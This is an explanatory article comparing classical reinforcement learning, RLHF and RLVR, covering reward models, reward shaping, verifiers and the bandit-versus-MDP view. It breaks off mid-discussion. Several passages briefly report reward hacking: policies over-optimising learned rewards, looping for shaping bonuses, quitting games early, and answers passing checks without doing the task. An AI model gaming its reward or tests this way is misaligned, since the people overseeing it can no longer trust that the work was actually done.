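# How classical reinforcement learning, RLHF and RLVR differ: where the reward comes from, whether actions change the state, and when the reward arrives

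## What do classical RL, RLHF and RLVR have in common, and where do they part?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that rates the result (the reward), and shifts towards actions that received higher rewards. Researchers developed it on control problems and games, where each action changes the situation for the next one. They now also use it to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem matches the known one.

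Classical RL, RLHF and RLVR can all use the same update rule. They differ in where the reward comes from, whether an action changes the state, and when the reward arrives.

### Balancing a pole on a cart

CartPole, a standard exercise in RL courses, can introduce the vocabulary. A program pushes a cart left or right along a frictionless track to keep a pole upright. The pole is attached to the cart by a joint with no motor. The figures here come from the *Cart Pole* documentation for Gymnasium, a widely used software library.

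The state is the situation at one moment. In CartPole it consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The two possible actions are a push to the left and a push to the right, always with the same force. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Before training, it gives both pushes roughly equal probability. After each push, the physics produces four new numbers, and this change is called a state transition. The effect of a push depends on how far the pole already leans, so a bad push now makes the next decision harder.

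An episode is one complete run. It starts with the pole almost upright and ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. Every step earns a reward of +1. The sum of these rewards is the return, so a run that ends after 20 steps has a return of 20, and the maximum is 500.

That sum often includes a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power *t*. At γ = 0.99, a point earned 100 steps from now counts as about 0.37, and a perfect CartPole run totals about 99 instead of 500.

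States, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor together make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an RL problem. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier. The probability of a whole episode is then a product, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised 2026), a textbook on training language models after pretraining, gives in compact notation. Written out factor by factor, it is

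$$\Pr(\tau)=\mu(s_0)\;\pi(a_0\mid s_0)\,p(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\;\pi(a_1\mid s_1)\,p(s_2\mid s_1,a_1)\cdots p(s_T\mid s_{T-1},a_{T-1}).$$

Here τ (tau) is the trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions over *T* steps. The first factor is the probability of the starting state. Each step then contributes the probability that the policy picks the action, π, and the probability that the environment answers with the next state, *p*. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return. With *r*₀ for the reward of the first step, *r*₁ for that of the second, and so on, this is

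$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots+\gamma^{T-1}r_{T-1}\big].$$

The formula gives the average total discounted reward over many runs of the policy. Tasks that never end need a γ below 1, because otherwise the sum can grow without limit.

### Raising the probability of what worked

Suppose a neural network with adjustable weights θ (theta) computes the policy. The gradient of *J* shows which small changes in θ raise *J*. Changing θ changes how probable each episode is, but not its reward. The rate of change of a probability equals the probability times the rate of change of its logarithm. Substituting this identity turns the gradient into an average over episodes, which a programmer can estimate by running the policy and recording what happens.

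The logarithm also turns the long product into a sum, with terms for the starting state, for the policy's choices and for the transitions. Only the policy's choices depend on θ, so everything else drops out and leaves the basic policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

*R*(τ) is the return of the episode. The update raises the log-probability of every action taken, in proportion to that return. If one CartPole episode lasts 20 steps and another lasts 200, each push in the second gets ten times the weight of each push in the first. The update reinforces all 200 pushes equally, though some were probably mistakes. Only averaging over many episodes separates the good pushes from the bad ones.

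In practice, programmers subtract a baseline, such as the average return, from each return. The difference is called the advantage. With an average of 110, the pushes in the short episode get a weight of −90 and become less likely, while those in the long one get +90. Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. Algorithms such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit the size of each update.

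Because the transition terms vanish, the update needs only samples of the environment's behaviour, not a formula for it. So it works for a cart on a track and equally well where there is hardly any environment.

### What a language model has learned before RL starts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them. The program draws one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. A response of 500 tokens therefore takes 500 draws, and its log-probability is the sum of the 500 log-probabilities. We use this sum to compute the policy gradient. Because a language model already assigns probabilities to each possible next token, it is already a policy, and RL only has to adjust its weights.

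The policy has also already been through pretraining, which teaches the model to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Most of its fluency and factual knowledge comes from this stage. A pretrained model continues text, which is not always what a user wants. In *Lecture 1* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert gives a pretrained model the opening words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A model with further training answers in a sentence or two about Bush and stops.

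The first part of that further training is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses to prompts. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system whose training method became the template for early chatbots, used about 10,000 such examples; Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, used about a million. By the time RL begins, the model can read a question and write a plausible answer, whereas a CartPole policy begins RL by pushing the cart left or right at random.

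### The same loop with a different reward

RL on a language model starts with a prompt from a dataset. The model samples one or more responses, something scores them, and the policy gradient makes the tokens of the better responses more likely. Training then moves on to the next batch of prompts. *Poly-EPO* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, compares this objective with that of classical RL. Classical RL maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards over a trajectory, while RL on a language model maximizes the expected value of *r*(*x*, *y*), the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*.

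Lambert lists three changes from standard RL to RLHF: a trained reward model replaces the environment's reward function, there are no state transitions because a response does not determine the next prompt, and one reward covers the entire response, normally without discounting. Researchers often treat the result as a contextual bandit, a one-step problem in which the learner sees a context, makes one choice and receives one reward. A survey for statisticians, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes many RLHF methods this way. RLHF also usually adds a KL penalty, which penalizes drifting away from the model that training started with.

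*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes RLVR as the RLHF framework with the reward model replaced by a verification function, which can be as simple as 1 if the answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The models also usually write out their reasoning before the answer. With this 0-or-1 reward and no discounting, the expected return equals the probability of a correct answer, as *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right three times. The average reward is 0.375, and subtracting it from each reward gives the three correct responses an advantage of +0.625 and the five wrong ones −0.375. The update then makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

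RLHF and RLVR both use a reward signal and policy-gradient optimisation to train a policy. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, says they share all their core machinery, including a KL constraint, but Lambert reports that many programs for training reasoning models now switch off the KL penalty.

Developers also combine RLHF and RLVR, so a single chatbot may well have had both kinds of training. After its supervised stage, Tülu 3 was trained on about a million preference pairs and then, with RLVR, on about 10,000 prompts. The final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, the 2025 reasoning model that did much to popularise RLVR, used both verifiable rewards and reward models.

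### Three columns

The first two columns of the table below largely follow Lambert's table comparing standard RL with RLHF, except that the discount has its own row here. The RLVR column and the bottom row are additions.

| | Classical RL | RLHF | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random weights | Pretrained language model | Pretrained language model |
| Reward source | The environment's reward function | Reward model trained on human or AI comparisons | Verifier, such as an answer match or unit tests |
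| State transitions | Yes: each action affects the next state | Typically none: the response does not set the next prompt | None between single-turn prompts; yes for agents |
| Action | One move in the environment | A whole response | A whole response, usually with reasoning before the answer |
| Reward timing | Often at every step | Usually once, for the whole response | Usually once, after the final answer |
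| Usual discount | Below 1 | 1 (none) | 1 (none) |
| Main difficulty, on the common account | Exploration | Over-optimisation | Generalisation to other tasks |

The "none" under transitions depends on treating the whole response as one action. If each token is an action instead, every token causes a transition, but a trivial one, since the next state is always the old text plus the new token.

Each column describes a typical case, but where the reward comes from, whether actions change the state and when the reward arrives can vary independently.

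In CartPole, the timing of the reward can change while the cart, the pole and the physics stay the same. Gymnasium offers an option under which every step earns 0 except the one that ends in failure, which earns −1. Under this option, the discount factor γ determines whether a longer run gets a higher return. With γ = 1, a run that fails at step 10 and a run that fails at step 400 both return −1, so the policy gradient has no signal favoring the longer run. With γ = 0.99, the early failure returns about −0.91 and the late one about −0.02.

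Learned rewards are also used outside language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as RL that learns from human feedback instead of an engineered reward function, and lists applications in continuous control, games and robotics. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games, where actions change the state, using a reward learned from people's preferences between clips of play. The language-model literature now uses "RLHF" in a narrower sense, which is the one used in the middle column.

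The third combination is now growing fastest in practice. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) studies language models as agents that act step by step in an environment that changes in response. It models the task as a full MDP with transitions, as for CartPole, but the verifiable reward arrives only at the end of the episode and the discount factor is typically 1. Such an agent therefore matches classical RL (the table's first column) in its transitions and RLVR (the third) in nearly everything else.

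Even the discount of 1 is a choice. Lambert defends it for RLHF because the reward rates the response as a whole, so giving some tokens less weight because of their position would be arbitrary. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* instead uses a discount below 1 for RLVR. If the only reward comes after the final answer, such a discount makes a correct answer worth less the longer the model took to reach it. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer is worth about 0.37 after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01 after 5,000. This is sensible if one is paying for the tokens, but arbitrary if one only wants a correct answer.

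### A claim about where the difficulty goes

RL on language models scores one whole response per prompt and starts from a pretrained model. The bottom row of the table reflects a common claim that, as a result, the main difficulty is no longer exploration, which means trying enough different actions to find any that earn a reward. In RLHF, the main difficulty is said to be over-optimisation, where the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure gets worse. In RLVR, it is said to be generalisation, or whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to others.

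The RLHF part of this claim is close to textbook opinion. Lambert calls over-optimisation a fundamental tension in all preference-based training, and the course notes *RL from Verifiable Rewards* describe using the reward model as a stand-in for human judgement as a fundamental vulnerability. The notes add that maths, code and formal proofs need no stand-in, because a program can check the result directly. Lambert likewise considers models robust to over-optimisation in maths and code. There is less support for the claim that generalisation is the main difficulty of RLVR. Lambert finds it remarkable that the gains extend to new questions and "(some) domains", and he attributes progress to the variety and depth of the available problems. Both remarks suggest that transfer has limits, but they don't establish that it is the main difficulty, so that cell of the table is an inference.

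If every sampled response scores 0, the policy gradient is exactly zero and the model learns nothing from the batch. Pretraining helps with exploration because a pretrained model will often get at least a few answers right, and it can learn from the rewards for those answers.

Exploration poses little difficulty in some classical RL tasks. In ordinary CartPole, for example, even a random policy collects points from the first step, and longer runs collect more. Over-optimisation occurs with hand-written reward functions as well as learned ones. Kaufmann and colleagues cite programs with hand-written rewards that piled up intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

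The claim also conflates two causes. Scoring a whole response at once turns a long chain of decisions into a single choice, and starting from a pretrained model changes how often that choice is rewarded. A language model with random weights could also be scored on whole responses, but almost nothing it wrote would pass a check. If exploration really has become easier, pretraining may explain most of the change, and the way the reward is set up rather little.

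## Where does the reward come from?

CartPole's reward of +1 per step is part of the task, but somebody had to write it. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, a system designer usually defines the reward in RL in terms of things a program can measure. A computer can then calculate it millions of times with very little compute. The hard part is finding the right formula, and for some tasks nobody knows one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. It isn't clear which function of the robot's sensors would measure success.

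The computer applies a hand-written reward exactly, so the typical error is that the formula rewards something the designer did not want. Designers can introduce such errors while trying to make learning easier.

### Bonuses along the way

A designer can reward success alone, with 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. That describes the task accurately, but a policy that starts with random moves may almost never receive the 1. Reward shaping adds a bonus, *F*, to the original reward, *r*, for steps that look helpful, and the program trains on *r* + *F*. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that the bonus can change which policy is best. A soccer program that earns a bonus for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

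In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the bicycle problem to a row of four positions with a goal beyond the last one. Each move earns −1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. If every move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a forward move earns +2 and a backward move still earns −1, so one step forward and one step back earn +1 together. Without discounting or a time limit, the bicycle can then collect more than 100 by moving back and forth without ever reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for every backward move fixes this, because going forward and back then earns −2 in total,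 as it did before the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this remedy works in general. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. The bonus for moving from *s* to *s*′ is

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

In the discounted return, the bonus at step *t* counts as γ^(*t*+1) Φ(*s*ₜ₊₁) − γ^*t* Φ(*s*ₜ). The first part cancels against the second part of the next step's bonus, and so on down the episode, until only the two ends remain:

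$$F(s_0,s_1)+\gamma F(s_1,s_2)+\cdots+\gamma^{T-1}F(s_{T-1},s_T)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

When the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, the bonuses add up to −Φ(*s*₀) whatever route the program took. All policies gain or lose the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. A single move within a loop can still earn a positive bonus, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can't raise its total bonus by looping. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change to the reward, apart from rescaling all of it by a positive factor, can make a worse policy come out best, unless the designer knows more about the particular task.

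The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. In the basic policy gradient, the term −Φ(*s*₀) is a baseline that depends on the starting state, so any speedup must come from algorithms such as PPO, which also use the rewards of individual steps.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this with PPO in 160 training runs on two small grid worlds. In one, where the program had to find the single gap in a line of lava, a potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning, while one based on straight-line distance did no better than no shaping. The straight-line potential also more than doubled the number of deaths in the lava early in training. Their analysis suggests this happened because death ends the episode, which makes the potential jump to 0. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore earns about +0.5 at once, while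 the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. The difference evens out over a whole episode, but a policy early in training has not learned that yet.

They also tried a bonus like Randløv and Alstrøm's, which rewarded progress toward the goal but did not penalize moving away from it. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task.

### From two responses to one score

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the example of explaining opportunity cost. Nobody has a formula for scoring an explanation on clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, but a person can read two explanations and pick the better one. RLHF uses many such choices to learn how to score a single response.

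The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. A reward model, typically a language model with an extra output layer, reads a prompt and a response and returns a number. Let *r*_A and *r*_B be its scores for two responses to the same prompt. The probability that a person prefers A is then

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

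The chance that the person prefers A depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's score is 1 point higher, 88% when it is 2 points higher and 95% when it is 3 points higher. As Christiano and colleagues note, Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

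Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become probable. With *w* for the response the person preferred and *l* for the other, the loss on one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log P(w\succ l)=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}}.$$

Suppose the network gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, which implies a probability of 0.73 that the person prefers A. The loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the person prefers A, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, if the person prefers B. The gradient raises the score of the preferred response and lowers the other by equal amounts, in proportion to the probability the network had given to the opposite choice. That probability is 0.27 if the person prefers A and 0.73 if the person prefers B, so a less probable choice changes the network more.

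The preference probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt doesn't change them. A score of 4 therefore means little without the scores of other responses to the same prompt. This does no harm in policy-gradient training that subtracts the average score of responses to the same prompt, because the subtraction removes any shared constant.

A more serious limit is that the loss doesn't account for how strongly each person prefers one response to the other. If 95 of 100 people prefer A for its slightly smoother wording, the best-fitting gap in reward between A and B is about 3. If, in another pair, 73 of 100 prefer A because B contains a dangerous mistake, and the other 27 missed it, the gap is about 1. The smoother wording therefore adds more reward than avoiding the mistake does.

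In RLHF, the reward comes from the people who compare responses, and from whoever wrote their instructions and chose the pairs. Their time is the main expense that a hand-written reward avoids, but an RLHF reward can cover qualities that people recognise and can't define. The reward network is trained to predict the raters' judgements, so it reproduces mistakes they share, and its predictions are unreliable for responses unlike any they compared. Training can then push the policy towards responses that the network scores too highly.

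### Learned rewards for robots and games

Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model on simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of the policy's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better one, declared a tie or declined to compare them. A neural network assigned a reward to each moment, and the sum of these rewards over a clip replaced *r* in the formula. An ordinary RL algorithm trained the policy on the predicted rewards while people continued to compare new clips.

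The policy never received the task's true score. The researchers also removed the usual episode endings, such as the restart when a robot falls over, because these would have revealed information about the goal. Otherwise, the setup was classical RL, with state transitions and a reward at every step, although people had judged only whole clips.

On eight robotics tasks, including a version of CartPole, RL with a reward learned from 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as ordinary RL with the true reward. The researchers also simulated a rater who always chose the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these simulated comparisons, the learned reward did slightly better than the true one. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because the network assigned reward to behaviour that usually comes before a reward.

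Results on the seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons for each, were more mixed. On *BeamRider* and *Pong*, 3,300 simulated comparisons were enough to bring the program close to ordinary RL, but on *Breakout* and *Space Invaders* the program never matched ordinary RL with simulated comparisons. With human comparisons, it did not clear the first level of *Q\*bert*, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On *Enduro*, a driving game, people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking other cars, and the program outperformed A3C, a standard RL algorithm that trained on the game's own score and rarely overtook anyone by chance. Each human-feedback result comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

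The labour was cheap because contractors needed only three to five seconds per comparison. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour. A learned reward is most useful for tasks like this, where they had no reward function.

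*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a follow-up that combined comparisons with recordings of expert play, used the games' built-in scores to measure the method's performance objectively. A chatbot's answer has no built-in score, so developers who doubt a reward model have to check it against human judgement or another model's ratings.

### Checking the answer

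In RLVR, a program again computes the reward. Lambert gives the example of asking a model for the sum of the prime numbers below 20. The model writes out 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 11 + 13 + 17 + 19 step by step and puts its result, 77, inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame. The verifier extracts the contents of that command and compares them with the stored answer. They match, so the reward is 1. The verifier doesn't check the working, so a response with two errors that cancel out also earns 1.

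For code, the verifier usually runs tests. In Lambert's example, the model must write a Python function that returns the *n*th Fibonacci number. The verifier runs the model's code and checks that inputs of 0, 1 and 10 give 0, 1 and 55. The reward is commonly 1 only if every test passes, though some developers give partial credit for each test passed. The verifier needs no reference solution, because any program that returns the right numbers for these three inputs passes, but it doesn't check any other input.

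Lambert, one of the researchers who coined the term RLVR, recalls that they first meant to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". "Verifiable" covers more cases. A sum has one true answer to compare with, but a coding task or a request to write in a particular format has many correct answers.

*Tulu 3* (2024), the paper on the model of the same name, introduced the term RLVR. The reward was 10 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, with a penalty of 10 for a response that hit the length limit before it ended. The training set had 29,946 prompts. About half were maths problems, 7,473 at primary-school level and 7,500 harder ones, and the verifier compared the final answer with the known one. The other half were instructions with a constraint, and each type of constraint had its own checking function. To check a minimum length, for example, a function would only have to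 count words.

The gains were modest and mostly in the areas the verifiers covered. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on the primary-school problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder ones. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on the primary-school problems, where it had little room to improve.

Tülu 3 also tested adding a reward model's score to the verifier's. This did worse than the verifier alone on the primary-school problems and made results on other tests noisier. The reward model was useful elsewhere, however. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict future reward, and training worked best when the value model started as a copy of a reward model. Such runs drew indirectly on human preferences even when their reward came entirely from a verifier.

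*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar choice on a larger scale. For R1-Zero, an experimental version that skipped supervised fine-tuning, the developers summed two rule-based rewards with equal weight. One was for a correct answer, which the verifier read from a fixed place such as a box, and the other was for following a format in which the model put its reasoning between two markers. If each is worth 1, a wrong answer in the right format still earns half the maximum. This matters only early in training, because once every response follows the format, they all get the same format reward and subtracting the average cancels it.

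DeepSeek-R1's developers avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks, for both final answers and intermediate steps, because they had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale RL. In R1's final training stage, they used reward models to score helpfulness and safety, which no rule could score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, argues that using reward models at this stage was feasible because earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning solid. The journal version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo, Yang and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in September 2025.

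Running a rule-based verifier takes little computing, though running a large test suite takes more than comparing two numbers. Collecting problems that have a known answer or good tests takes more resources. A verifier also cannot reward a clear explanation of opportunity cost. It makes errors when an answer passes the check without doing the task, or when a correct answer is in a form that the rule does not recognise.

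### When a language model does the checking

Many recent reward sources fit neither the RLHF column nor the RLVR column. They are easier to classify if we separate what sets the standard for a good response from what applies it.

| Reward source | What sets the standard | What applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | A designer's formula | A program |
| Reward model | People's comparisons | A trained network |
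| AI feedback | A language model's comparisons | Usually a trained network |
| Answer match or unit tests | A reference answer or test cases | A program |
| Model-based verifier | A reference answer | A language model |
| Rubric | Written criteria | A language model |

AI feedback is closest to RLHF. A language model compares the responses in place of a person, and the rest of the training can stay the same. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) say in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that this greatly reduces the cost of labelling but introduces its own biases. Models tend to prefer their own writing, and their choice can depend on which response comes first.

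The language model can also supply the reward directly. Pan and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A developer can ask the model whether a response is correct and use the probability it assigns to the word "yes" as the score, or have it write a critique before giving a verdict. A critique at least identifies faults in the response, whereas an ordinary reward model returns only a number.

A model-based verifier starts from a reference answer, as in RLVR, but uses a language model to decide whether the response matches it. This is useful when the answer is more complicated than a single number. The same piecewise function, for instance, can be written with its cases in a different order or its conditions in a different notation. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) compared math-verify, a widely used rule-based program, with o3, a reasoning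 model from OpenAI, on answers such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. People reviewed 168 cases in which the two verifiers disagreed and judged o3 to be right in 158 of them (94%).

That is strong evidence against the rule-based program on answers of this kind. The 94% figure isn't o3's overall accuracy, though, because the sample leaves out every case in which both verifiers made the same mistake. The test also used a fixed set of answers. Judging answers from a policy that is being trained to maximize reward from o3 is harder, and DeepSeek's objection to neural reward models concerned that case.

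With a rubric, the designer writes a list of criteria for a prompt, and a language model marks the response against each one. For the question about opportunity cost, the list might require a correct definition, a concrete example and fewer than 150 words. A response that meets two of the three would earn 0.67 if the criteria count equally. A program could check the word count, but checking the definition requires judgement. The designer writes the reward by hand, as in classical RL, but in sentences that a model has to interpret.

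Aggarwal and colleagues regard rubrics as a special case of a more general method, in which a language model compares several responses and works out the relevant criteria in its own reasoning. They first train this model as a judge with verifiable rewards, as in RLVR, and then use its comparisons to train the policy, as in RLHF. In their experiments, this did better than both scalar reward models and rule-based verifiers on maths and physics problems, and also on instructions that have no checkable answer.

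## Does writing a response involve state transitions, or is it a one-step choice?

A language model usually makes hundreds of choices, one for each token, before a reward model or a verifier scores its response. Researchers describe this process either as one choice or as a series of choices that each change the state.

In the bandit description, the prompt *x* is the context and the whole response *y* is a single action. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^500 possible responses of 500 tokens, so no program could try more than a tiny fraction of them. The model can still learn because the same weights produce every response, so an update that makes one response more likely also makes similar responses more likely.

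Described token by token, writing a response is an MDP with many steps. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action as the next token. The environment always appends that token to the state, so all the randomness comes from how the policy samples tokens.

### Both descriptions give the same update

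Because the environment only appends tokens, every transition factor in the probability of an episode is 1. For a response of *T* tokens, this leaves

$$\pi(y_1\mid x)\cdot 1\cdot\pi(y_2\mid x,y_1)\cdot 1\cdots\pi(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})=\pi(y\mid x).$$

A response whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.18, whether we call it three actions or one.

The returns match as well. With a single reward at the end and no discounting, the rewards in the token description add up to *r*(*x*, *y*), the reward for the whole response. Since every response has the same probability and the same return in both descriptions, the expected return is also the same:

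$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

The bandit version of the policy gradient contains a single log-probability, that of the whole response, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big].$$

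The right-hand side is the basic policy gradient for an episode of *T* steps whose return is *r*(*x*, *y*). Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, derives the same result in the opposite direction, starting with the policy gradient for a full MDP and substituting transitions that only append tokens. The match still holds with a KL penalty, because the per-token penalties add up to the penalty on the whole response.

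Treating a response as a single choice or as a sequence of token choices gives the same update on average. The token-by-token description also lets a program estimate the chance of success partway through a response, or restart from a partial one.

### Ten coins

Transition probabilities also drop out of the policy gradient for CartPole, so their absence can't be what separates language models from classical RL. Cai instead looks at where the states come from. In full RL, a good policy reaches states where more reward is available, whereas a language model's response doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

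A response doesn't change which prompt comes next, but its early tokens affect the later ones, as early actions in an episode of CartPole affect what happens later. For example, a model that opens a proof with a false claim has to continue from it.

A plan fixed in advance can't use information that arrives later. Suppose a program plays a game with *n* fair coin flips. After each flip, it reads the result and picks heads or tails. At the end, it receives a reward of 1 if every pick matched its coin and 0 otherwise. A fixed plan, such as "heads, heads, tails", matches each coin with probability 1/2, so it succeeds with probability 2^(−*n*), which is about 0.1% for 10 coins and about one in a million for 20. A policy that picks the side each coin shows always succeeds.

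The bandit description fails for this game because the program would have to make all its picks at once, before the first coin lands, and no such choice has a better than 2^(−*n*) chance of winning.

Now suppose that all the coins lie on the table before the first pick. A plan made after looking at the table always succeeds, so choosing everything at once loses nothing. Single-turn text generation is like this second game because the prompt is given at the start and no outside information arrives between tokens. The model draws its tokens at random, but the draws come from its own policy and add no information about the task. For each prompt some response has the highest reward, and choosing tokens one by one cannot earn more on average than always giving that response. The argument no longer applies once a tool returns a result or a user replies mid-episode, because new information then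 arrives from outside.

By this test, CartPole is closer to a bandit than it looks. Its starting position is random but its physics is deterministic, so someone who knew both could work out all 500 pushes in advance. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) show in *REBEL* that this holds generally. If transitions are deterministic, the starting state and the list of actions determine every later state, so the whole list can count as one arm of a bandit. Their algorithm, which they present in bandit terms, therefore applies to any deterministic MDP. However, a CartPole program isn't given the physics and has to learn from experience what a push does, whereas with text the effect of an action on the state is always the same and known exactly.

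A fixed plan can reach as much reward as choosing token by token, but it may still be hard to find. To multiply 37 by 24, a model might write 740, then 148, then 888. The first two numbers follow from the prompt, so they add no information, but writing them means the model doesn't have to compute the whole product before writing the first token of the answer.

### From translation to chatbots

The bandit description is older than RLHF for chatbots. Cai traces it to research on interactive machine translation, where a system improves from its users' reactions. A user who reads one translation can rate only that one, just as a gambler who plays one slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", learns nothing about what the other machines would have paid.

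In 2017, Kreutzer et al. and Nguyen et al. trained translation systems on this kind of feedback. They simulated users with a program that scored each translation against a reference translation. The source sentence was the context and the complete translation was the action. Cai finds no marked difference between the algorithm for such a system and the one for RLHF.

The 2022 InstructGPT paper describes its setup as a "bandit environment". The environment presents a prompt, receives a response, returns the reward model's score and ends the episode. OpenAI nevertheless trained the model with PPO, an algorithm developed for control problems with many steps.

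Gao and colleagues find this choice odd. They argue that control problems need a value model to reduce the noise from random starting weights and from chance in the environment, but that fine-tuning a language model involves neither. PPO also has to keep four large models in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value model. Their alternative, REBEL, has no value model. It samples two responses to each prompt and adjusts the policy so that the shift in their relative log-probability is proportional to the difference between their rewards. REBEL outperformed PPO on a summarisation task with a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

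### Is it still reinforcement learning?

If a response is a single choice, RL may be the wrong name for the training. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) comes close to saying so. It starts from two assumptions behind the training of DeepSeek-R1 and similar models. The first is that the state is just the list of actions so far. The second is that a single reward arrives at the end and training spreads it evenly over all the tokens. The paper argues that these assumptions together turn the MDP into a contextual bandit and reduce GRPO to a form of supervised fine-tuning.

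They call this form filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. The current model answers a batch of problems, and a verifier marks each answer as correct or wrong. Training then raises the log-probability of the correct answers, as ordinary fine-tuning does with example responses. In the main version, it also lowers the log-probability of the wrong answers. The updated model then answers the next batch.

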